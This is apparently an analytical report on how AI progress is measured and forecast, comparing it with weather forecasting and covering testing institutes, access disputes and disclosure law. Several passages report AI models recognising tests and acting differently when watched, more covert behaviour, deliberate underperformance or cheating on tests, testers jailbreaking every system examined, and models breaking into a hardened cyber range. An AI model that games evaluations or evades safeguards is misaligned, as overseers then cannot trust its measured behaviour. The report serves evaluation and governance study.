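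A published summary can also be less informative than the private report without being false. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

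Developers have started to publish more, and OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI also released figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of text, and called on others to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. The number depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies could compare results only after agreeing on both. Weather centres similarly had to agree on which seasonal averages to subtract.

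### Work that a program cannot mark

Most of these measurements use tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks involve no cooperation with others and rarely penalize mistakes, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. He therefore thinks the series provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

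METR accepts part of this. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in someone's job, and compares the people it timed to new employees who do not yet know the project. It has also found that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Even if the measure is a poor guide to employment, it can still show that one model is better than another at programming, which is closer to what METR set out to measure.

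Benchmark results can be compared more directly with data on work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that benchmark-based time horizons at 80 per cent success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's, and finds that the gap is growing. OpenAI's October figures also suggest shorter horizons than the benchmarks do, since a 46 per cent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50 per cent horizon of around three hours or less. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similarly detailed data.

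METR's November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to the choices that direct research, but they take a lot of work to mark, and other judges might disagree with the results.

In July METR tried a measure called the expenditure horizon, which needs no pass mark. It is the budget above which people are better value than AI systems, based on what each spends to achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 a run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's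 *METR introduces a new metric*. Because the score is an amount of improvement, it doesn't stop at 100 per cent. The human side of the comparison is weak, though, because it relies on an AI model's estimates and interviews with two contributors.

### How forecasters find out whether they were right

Many prominent AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, surveys panels of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In spring 2026, the median expert forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the community forecast in July was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

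Much of the difference comes from the definitions. FRI's demanding definition requires a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can say which group forecast better. The best available evidence comes from questions with earlier deadlines. In a 2022 FRI tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

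A common score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters score $(1-0.023)^2$, or 0.95, and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One question is weak evidence, since events with a probability of 2.3 per cent happen about once in 43 times. But FRI says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

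*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains enough dated predictions to be checked early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. After METR's Anthropic report, thezvi judged the acceleration of research to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam thinks the scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do, based on its success on real tasks. Whether the scenario is too fast or too slow depends on the measure, and the AI Futures Project and its critics never agreed on one in advance.

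Even a precise forecast of a published number can be hard to score. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50 per cent horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. By March, when Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

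Weather centres score forecasts of this kind with the continuous ranked probability score. Suppose we simplify Cotra's forecast to three equally likely values of 15, 24 and 40 hours, and suppose the year had ended with GPT-5.6 Sol in the lead. The same forecast would score about 9.5 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 39 hours if it left those attempts out, and at least 238 hours if it counted them as successes. Weather services decide how to count such cases before anyone makes the forecast. METR's longer tasks from November add another choice that Cotra could not have known about.

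Forecasters also revise their predictions. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes how the AI Futures Project and others changed their dates after METR's report on Anthropic. Revising is sensible, but a forecaster judged only by the latest version will always look fairly good. The weather archive TIGGE keeps both the ten-day and one-day forecasts for the same date, so researchers can score each at its own range. Readers who want to check an AI forecaster's earlier predictions mostly have to search through old posts.

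Official assessments are slower and can fall behind AI progress. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support, first appeared in January 2025. By October its leaders had published an interim update because a yearly report could not keep up (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). In those months the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent.

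### Weather functions and their AI counterparts

AI forecasting has some version of every function in the weather forecasting system. The largest gaps are in exchange and scoring. Even if public tests improved a good deal, forecasters could still lack access to the newest models, and better access would not help much if they kept answering different questions.

| Function | In weather forecasting | What exists for AI | What is missing |
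|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Stations, balloons and satellites measure the whole globe every day | METR and others test released models; developers track their own unreleased models and research | Regular outside measurements of unreleased models, and of work that a program cannot mark |
| Standardise | Common observing times, units, message formats and scoring rules | Shared software such as Inspect; some widely used benchmarks | Agreed rules on test conditions and cheating, and common definitions for developers' own figures |
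| Exchange | Members must share core data free of charge | METR's public data, Epoch's collections, and figures that developers choose to release | A duty to share a minimum set of data, with protection for trade secrets |
| Process | Centres combine observations into an analysis several times a day | METR's fitted curves, Epoch's index, and the International AI Safety Report | A frequent estimate of the present state that combines public and private data |
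| Score | Centres score every forecast by common rules and exchange the results monthly | FRI's panels, Metaculus, and forecasters who grade themselves | Many short-range forecasts of the same quantities, with rules for the outcome fixed in advance and every version kept |

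## How governments and outside testers get access to AI systems

Anyone can test a released AI model, but testing an unreleased one requires the developer's cooperation. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, if possible before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have agreements with leading American developers. The institutes could give forecasters measurements that trend trackers cannot make, depending on what developers let them see and what the institutes then publish.

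### What the British institute tests and publishes

The British government founded AISI in November 2023. Its staff measure what models can do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and try to get round the safeguards that stop a model from helping an attacker. They test models before and after release and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

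AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri's opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) points out. Developers have a reason to share anyway, because AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities that attackers might otherwise have found first. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work of this kind that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025. Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

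The public often doesn't know which models AISI has seen. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. He replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A developer can therefore withhold a model from AISI without outsiders noticing, whereas anyone can see on WMO's monitoring website when a weather station stops reporting.

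AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of testing. AI systems completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. Over the same period, their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

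The report makes no policy recommendations, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to publish it regularly. Its most useful finding for forecasters was that the length of some hacking tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By May 2026 the doubling had become faster, according to AISI. If the doubling time fell to four months, the length would grow eightfold in a year, so forecasters who relied on an annual report could soon be using badly outdated figures.

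AISI also publishes results for named models. On 1 December 2026 it described how two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and securing. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research systems' administrator. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

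Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports five hours and 18 minutes and $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This was presumably its fastest run, so a forecaster who compared it with GPT-6 Astra's median would greatly overestimate the improvement.

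AISI listed many reasons for caution, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that the network had no human defenders, and that one of the usual Windows protections was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected servers more easily than AISI had intended. But AISI regards the result as a lower bound, because a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved it.

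AISI staff had expected the Zero Energy test to remain difficult for some time, but both models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). AISI can no longer use it to tell which model is better at breaking in, except by comparing their speed and cost. Makers of public benchmarks face the same problem, although AISI has more money and earlier access.

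AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra but published these results two weeks after OpenAI had put the model on general sale. The prime minister saw the findings before the public did. Early access can therefore warn a government and help a developer fix problems without giving outside forecasters any earlier information.

### The American institute and its silence

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 the government had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published work appeared under the earlier names.

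OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. All of these agreements are voluntary, and Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

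Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can also see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

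The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the institute's reports on particular systems had stopped appearing. The institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. One director lasted only a few days in April, and his replacement resigned within months.

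Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political advisers could change or suppress findings that might embarrass the technology industry. Others expect that closer ties to the president will bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more money would not help outside forecasters if the institute still published nothing.

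The rules for some of the American tests are also secret. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document or the measures that testers would use (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking capabilities. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

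Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a successful attack could help criminals, and developers could train their models on published questions. But the government could still publish how many tasks a model attempted, how many it completed, and how the testers counted cheating. American car regulators, for example, publish the results of their own crash tests, and manufacturers still have to make the next car safe.

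### An international network for methods

The British and American institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other eight members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The new name reflects a narrower focus on how to measure AI systems.

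Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*. It covers automated tests, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers, and is mainly for evaluators who work for neither governments nor AI developers. It recommends that they decide what to measure before they begin, keep complete records of each run, report how uncertain the results are, and check for cheating. It also recommends that they report any signs that a model recognised it was being tested, because the model might behave differently in normal use.

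Much of the guidance concerns "elicitation", which means adjusting the instructions and settings to find out what a model can do. Poor instructions can make a capable model look weak, but trying many versions and reporting the best can make a model look too strong. To avoid overstating the result, evaluators should keep some questions back for the final score. As a rule of thumb, they should look first at a handful of separate questions, then use 70 to 80 per cent of the main set for adjustments and the rest only for scoring.

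Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each correctly, however the instructions are worded. An evaluator tries 20 wordings on 75 of the questions. If the scores vary independently, the best wording will score about 61 per cent by luck alone. On the 25 questions she held back, that wording should score about 50 per cent. This second score is fair but very imprecise, because with only 25 questions the standard error is 10 percentage points. The guidance therefore treats the number of questions as more important than the exact percentages.

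The network's document recommends the same marking rules for every model, but lets evaluators choose between giving all models identical instructions and giving each model the instructions that work best for it. Both choices are sensible, depending on the purpose, but two evaluators who follow the document can publish different scores for the same model. WMO's scoring manual gives weather centres much less freedom.

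The guidance also doesn't cover tests of AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps, although it says much of its advice applies to them too. These tests, which include METR's time horizons and AISI's Zero Energy, matter most for current forecasts. The guidance excludes studies of how much AI helps a person carry out a task, as well as the interpretation of results. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

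The guidance does not require members to share results with each other. It sets out only what evaluators "should" do, and the network has no equivalent of Resolution 40's list of the minimum data that members must share.

Some pairs of institutes have agreed to share more with each other. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in April 2024 that it and its American counterpart had agreed to test models jointly and to share research findings and access to models. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions on chemical weapons. An institute that followed this advice could publish scores that forecasters could use, but each institute decides for itself what to publish.

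### The access dispute of 2026

The British institute's access to American models became uncertain in September 2026. In June it was still one of a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to a minister's statement in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same month the United States temporarily restricted foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

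On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that it offers only to approved partners. For the first time, Anthropic did not let AISI test a model before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that American organisations had received access and British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift" among American companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

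OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

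A senior American official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies were American. If so, the policy seems to have put American reviewers first without always excluding British ones, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra. But a delay can have much the same effect as a ban. If a company finishes a model three weeks before release and the American review takes all three weeks, AISI cannot test the model before the public gets it.

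The White House request may also explain Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, but Anthropic had not given a reason when ITPro reported the decision in September. The company might have restricted such a capable hacking model on its own initiative.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

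Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. In his speech, quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had worked with American officials and developers for several weeks to keep its access to models before release. The testing of Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence of the reversal, because the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

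Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, but Narayan acknowledged that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express). Later that month the government announced another £120 million for AISI (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The money can pay for testers and computers, but AISI still has no right to see the models as a result of it.

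The December Zero Energy results are better evidence that access to OpenAI's models had resumed, or had never fully stopped, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. They do not show whether the same is true of Anthropic's models. AISI said it planned to run the test on other companies' models too. Britain also wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree on common principles for advanced AI, which might eventually make access less dependent on goodwill.

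Voluntary access can also distort the results testers publish. If two of ten new models are unusually good at hacking, but developers share only one of those two along with the eight ordinary models, testers will find that one model in nine is dangerous, or 11 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Forecasters can correct for this only if they know that a model is missing. A missing weather station causes a milder version of the problem because other stations and satellites still observe much of the air around it, whereas no other company's model can substitute for Mythos 5.1.

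### Duties in law and voluntary promises

A law can give a government a stronger claim to information than an agreement that a company can end, but it doesn't necessarily make much more information public.

| Arrangement | Who receives information, and what | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission: technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents | A summary of each model's training data, and a list of the models under the strictest rules |
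| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office: reports of safety incidents | Developers' safety protocols and the office's yearly reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts: access inside the company | No fixed minimum |
| White House accord | Independent auditors: evidence on whether systems work as intended | No audit results among the reported terms |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute estimate would be well above it.

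The technical documents include the number of parameters and the computing power used in training. The Commission can ask a developer for a figure that Epoch has to estimate from outside, sometimes only to within a factor of four. But the Act protects trade secrets, so the answer doesn't become public. Forecasters would benefit if the Commission published totals or ranges, but the Act doesn't require this.

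The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has no comparable power. But the Commission's power is for checking compliance or investigating serious risks, and the Act doesn't set up a regular series of measurements. The rules also apply mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

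Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. Its safety section requires their tests to be valid and reproducible, according to the network's guidance. A test is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get the same result, which makes it a stronger basis for comparison than a developer's own summary.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's 2025 law. It will require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened. The state could learn quickly about a dangerous event from these reports, but it will learn less about ordinary progress, because a model can become much more capable without causing an incident.

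President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The task force's statement has less legal force than a statute, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The arrangement could fill the largest gap in outside measurement, because embedded evaluators can follow a model during training and see how staff use it, which an institute cannot do when it receives a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

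Developers can still limit what embedded evaluators see, or stop using them. They can also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. Outsiders then had to trust METR's judgement, much as readers of a company's accounts trust its auditor. But financial auditors work under laws and common standards, and embedded AI evaluators have hardly any of either.

The White House accord of 29 September is broader and vaguer. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to prevent their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported in November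 that the administration had not said how it would monitor it.

Forecasters want to know whether a company's newest model is better than the last, but an auditor might check only whether the company follows its own safety procedures. So even public audit reports might add little to the record of AI progress unless the auditors also published test results.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, told the Associated Press that the growing number of internal and private evaluators leaves the role of government testing unclear. Private evaluators may have better access, while a government institute can use secret intelligence about likely attackers. They could complement each other by sharing results, but neither the accord nor the reported promises require them to.

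### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations has tried to give all governments a common account of the evidence through its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has 40 members from every region. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. A full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

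The panel found that only developers have some of the information others need to judge advanced AI. It also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Together, these problems make forecasting more valuable and more difficult, because the earliest evidence of a change often appears inside the companies.

The UN says the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. But the United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. It called the panel an overreach by the UN, complained that the selection had not been transparent, and warned that authoritarian governments could influence such bodies.

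Scientists who serve in a personal capacity can still face pressure from an employer or home government that can affect their careers. But the American objection is about who selects the members and does not show that any particular finding is wrong. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, also leads the earlier International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports does not amount to two fully separate assessments reaching the same conclusion.

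The panel reviews existing evidence and has no power to demand data from companies. A panel with other members might interpret the published studies differently, but it would still have no right to see an unreleased model.

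## Whether the weather arrangements could be copied for AI

The case for copying the weather arrangements is an argument from analogy. Shared observations and common scores helped weather forecasts improve. People who forecast AI progress have little of either, so providing both should improve their forecasts in a similar way.

The weather record supports the first step only in part, because better models and methods also produced much of the improvement, and nobody knows how much common scores contributed. Even a faithful copy of the weather system would therefore not guarantee a particular gain.

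AI also differs from the atmosphere in ways that might stop the same tools from working. Researchers who draw lessons from nuclear arms control have a similar worry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the objection that software is diffuse and changes quickly, whereas nuclear material is tangible, and finds that many researchers oppose copying any single institution. Governments can still borrow parts of a weather institution if the conditions that make those parts work also exist in AI.

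### What a developer would get in return

Eos' *WMO Weathered the Cold War, but Can It Survive Capitalism?* quotes Paul Edwards, who wrote a book on climate data and compares the exchange of weather data to the postal service: "It's better for everyone if they let the mail cross the border." Every country needs readings from elsewhere to forecast its own weather. OpenAI would like to see Google's training figures but doesn't need them to build a model, and anything it discloses about itself may help Google take its customers.

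In the earlier example of ten countries, sharing cost a country only its lost sales. Suppose instead that each of five developers gains 1 from seeing one rival's figures and loses 2 when one rival sees its own. If all five share, each gains 4 and loses 8. They are all better off if nobody shares, so a threat to end the exchange would not persuade any of them to keep sharing.

A law could get round this, because the people who most need the figures are not the developers' rivals. National statistical offices already collect confidential figures from competing companies, which are often legally required to answer, and publish only totals. AI developers could report to a public body on the same terms. But countries share weather data mainly because they gain from it, whereas this arrangement would depend on governments being willing to compel their own companies to report.

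Totals also protect companies less when few companies report. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With five, each learns only the combined figure for the other four, which is much less useful.

Developers have a stronger common interest in sharing accident reports. If one company's agents break out of a test environment, other companies that use similar software can check for the same vulnerability. The company that sends the warning may damage its reputation, but it will also want to hear about its rivals' accidents.

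Some figures are much more sensitive than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and with what effects. It rates benchmark results as low in sensitivity and the division of a company's computing power among its activities as high, because rivals could use that division to judge the company's resources and research productivity. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used for the main stage of training. For several of the more sensitive measures, the paper recommends confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals.

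Dangerous knowledge is easier to keep out of numerical test results. A count of the hacking tasks a model completed doesn't show how it completed them, although a criminal might use the count to choose a model.

A publication delay can protect trade secrets, much as TIGGE's two-day delay protected centres that sold fresh forecasts. But AI figures go out of date quickly. If a quantity doubles every $D$ months, a figure published $d$ months late is too low by a factor of $2^{d/D}$. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month delay makes a figure too low by a factor of about 1.7.

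### Measuring something that reacts

Thermometers in Iceland and Japan measure the same quantity in the same unit. AI capability has no such unit, and both METR's time horizon and Epoch's index depend on which tasks they include. Statistical offices have a similar problem with inflation, since what people buy changes over the years. They track the price of a fixed basket of goods, replace some items at a time, and link the old basket to the new one by pricing both for the same period. A testing body could replace AI tasks in the same way and get a series that is comparable over time, though people would still argue about which tasks to include.

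Forecasters could also rely more on quantities that have units, such as money and arithmetic operations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes one such measure, the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. If developers needed $10^{25}$ operations last year and half as many this year, training has become twice as efficient. But this figure also depends on scale. The paper cites a comparison in which the design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

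Developers can train a model on the kinds of task that appear in a test, which may raise its score more than it improves the model's general ability. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from learning the answers, but developers can still train it on similar tasks. They have more reason to do so if a government uses the score to decide whether they may sell the model.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the two correctly 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Of each company's closed models, the newest did best.

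Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Their results don't show whether it would do so unprompted or act on it. The scores also depend on which conversation records are used. In one experiment, every model judged conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so researchers need common rules even for measuring how well models detect tests.

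*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments that give some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The experiments were run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The experimenters observed more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in a test.

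Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. Testers will see it misbehave in 2 per cent of tests. If its successor misbehaves in 15 per cent of real tasks but recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 1.5 per cent and report an improvement. In tests of ability, scores can be too low or too high, because a model may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

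An AI model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, whereas air pressure is the same whether or not anyone measures it. Testers can make their tasks look more like real work and compare the results with data from monitoring real use. But they can't correct a test score precisely without knowing how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

Companies may also react to being measured. Chan and colleagues warn that developers could understate how much of their research AI does, for fear that governments will intervene. Good results, on the other hand, help a company advertise and recruit. If reported automation fell after a new law, forecasters could not tell whether companies were automating less or just reporting less of it.

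A false weather report is easier to catch than a false report from an AI developer, because it will often disagree with reports from neighbouring stations and with the earlier forecast. Auditors of AI developers have weaker checks, such as comparing reported training compute with chip purchases and electricity bills. Some proposals would have chips record their own work, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such metering does not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on.

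### Feedback, rare results and missing equations

Forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but forecasting that AI will soon speed up its own development could affect whether it does. Investors might respond by paying for more chips, and governments by restricting training. If the speed-up then didn't happen, nobody could tell whether the forecast was wrong or the restrictions had prevented it.

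Meteorologists would have the same trouble if they forecast deaths from a storm, because warnings make people leave. They can score their forecast of the storm instead. AI forecasters can't separate an event from people's response to it so neatly, but they can attach conditions to their forecasts. For example, they could predict next year's time horizon on the assumption that no new law limits training, and leave the forecast unscored if such a law passes. This gives them fewer forecasts to score, when they already have few.

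Suppose one forecaster's errors are on average 20 per cent smaller than another's, but the difference has a standard deviation of 60 per cent across questions. Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent, half the size of the average difference, would take $(60/10)^2=36$ independent results. At one result a year, the comparison would take 36 years.

If a public body released four figures for each of five developers every quarter, forecasters would have 80 results a year. Many of these would rise and fall together, because developers use similar methods and chips. If $m$ results arrive together and the average correlation between them is $\rho$, then $n$ results contain about as much information as

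$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 results a quarter and a correlation of 0.3, the 80 results are worth about 12, and the comparison takes three years. That is slow for a weather forecaster but a great improvement on waiting for AGI.

Good data would still not produce a forecast by themselves. Meteorologists have physical equations that turn an analysis into tomorrow's weather, while AI forecasters mostly extend trends. The closest they have to an equation describes how quickly software improves. If $A$ is the efficiency of AI software and $L$ is the amount of research effort, a common version is

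$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $k$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, so the rate of progress is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $r=\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With $\lambda=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$, a hundredfold gain in efficiency makes progress 2.5 times as fast. With $\lambda=0.4$ and $\beta=0.5$, the same gain slows it by more than a third.

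Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation if $r$ stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared. They call the uncertainty substantial. Months-long training runs or a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. Unlike meteorologists, people forecasting AI progress do not know the form of the equations that govern it.

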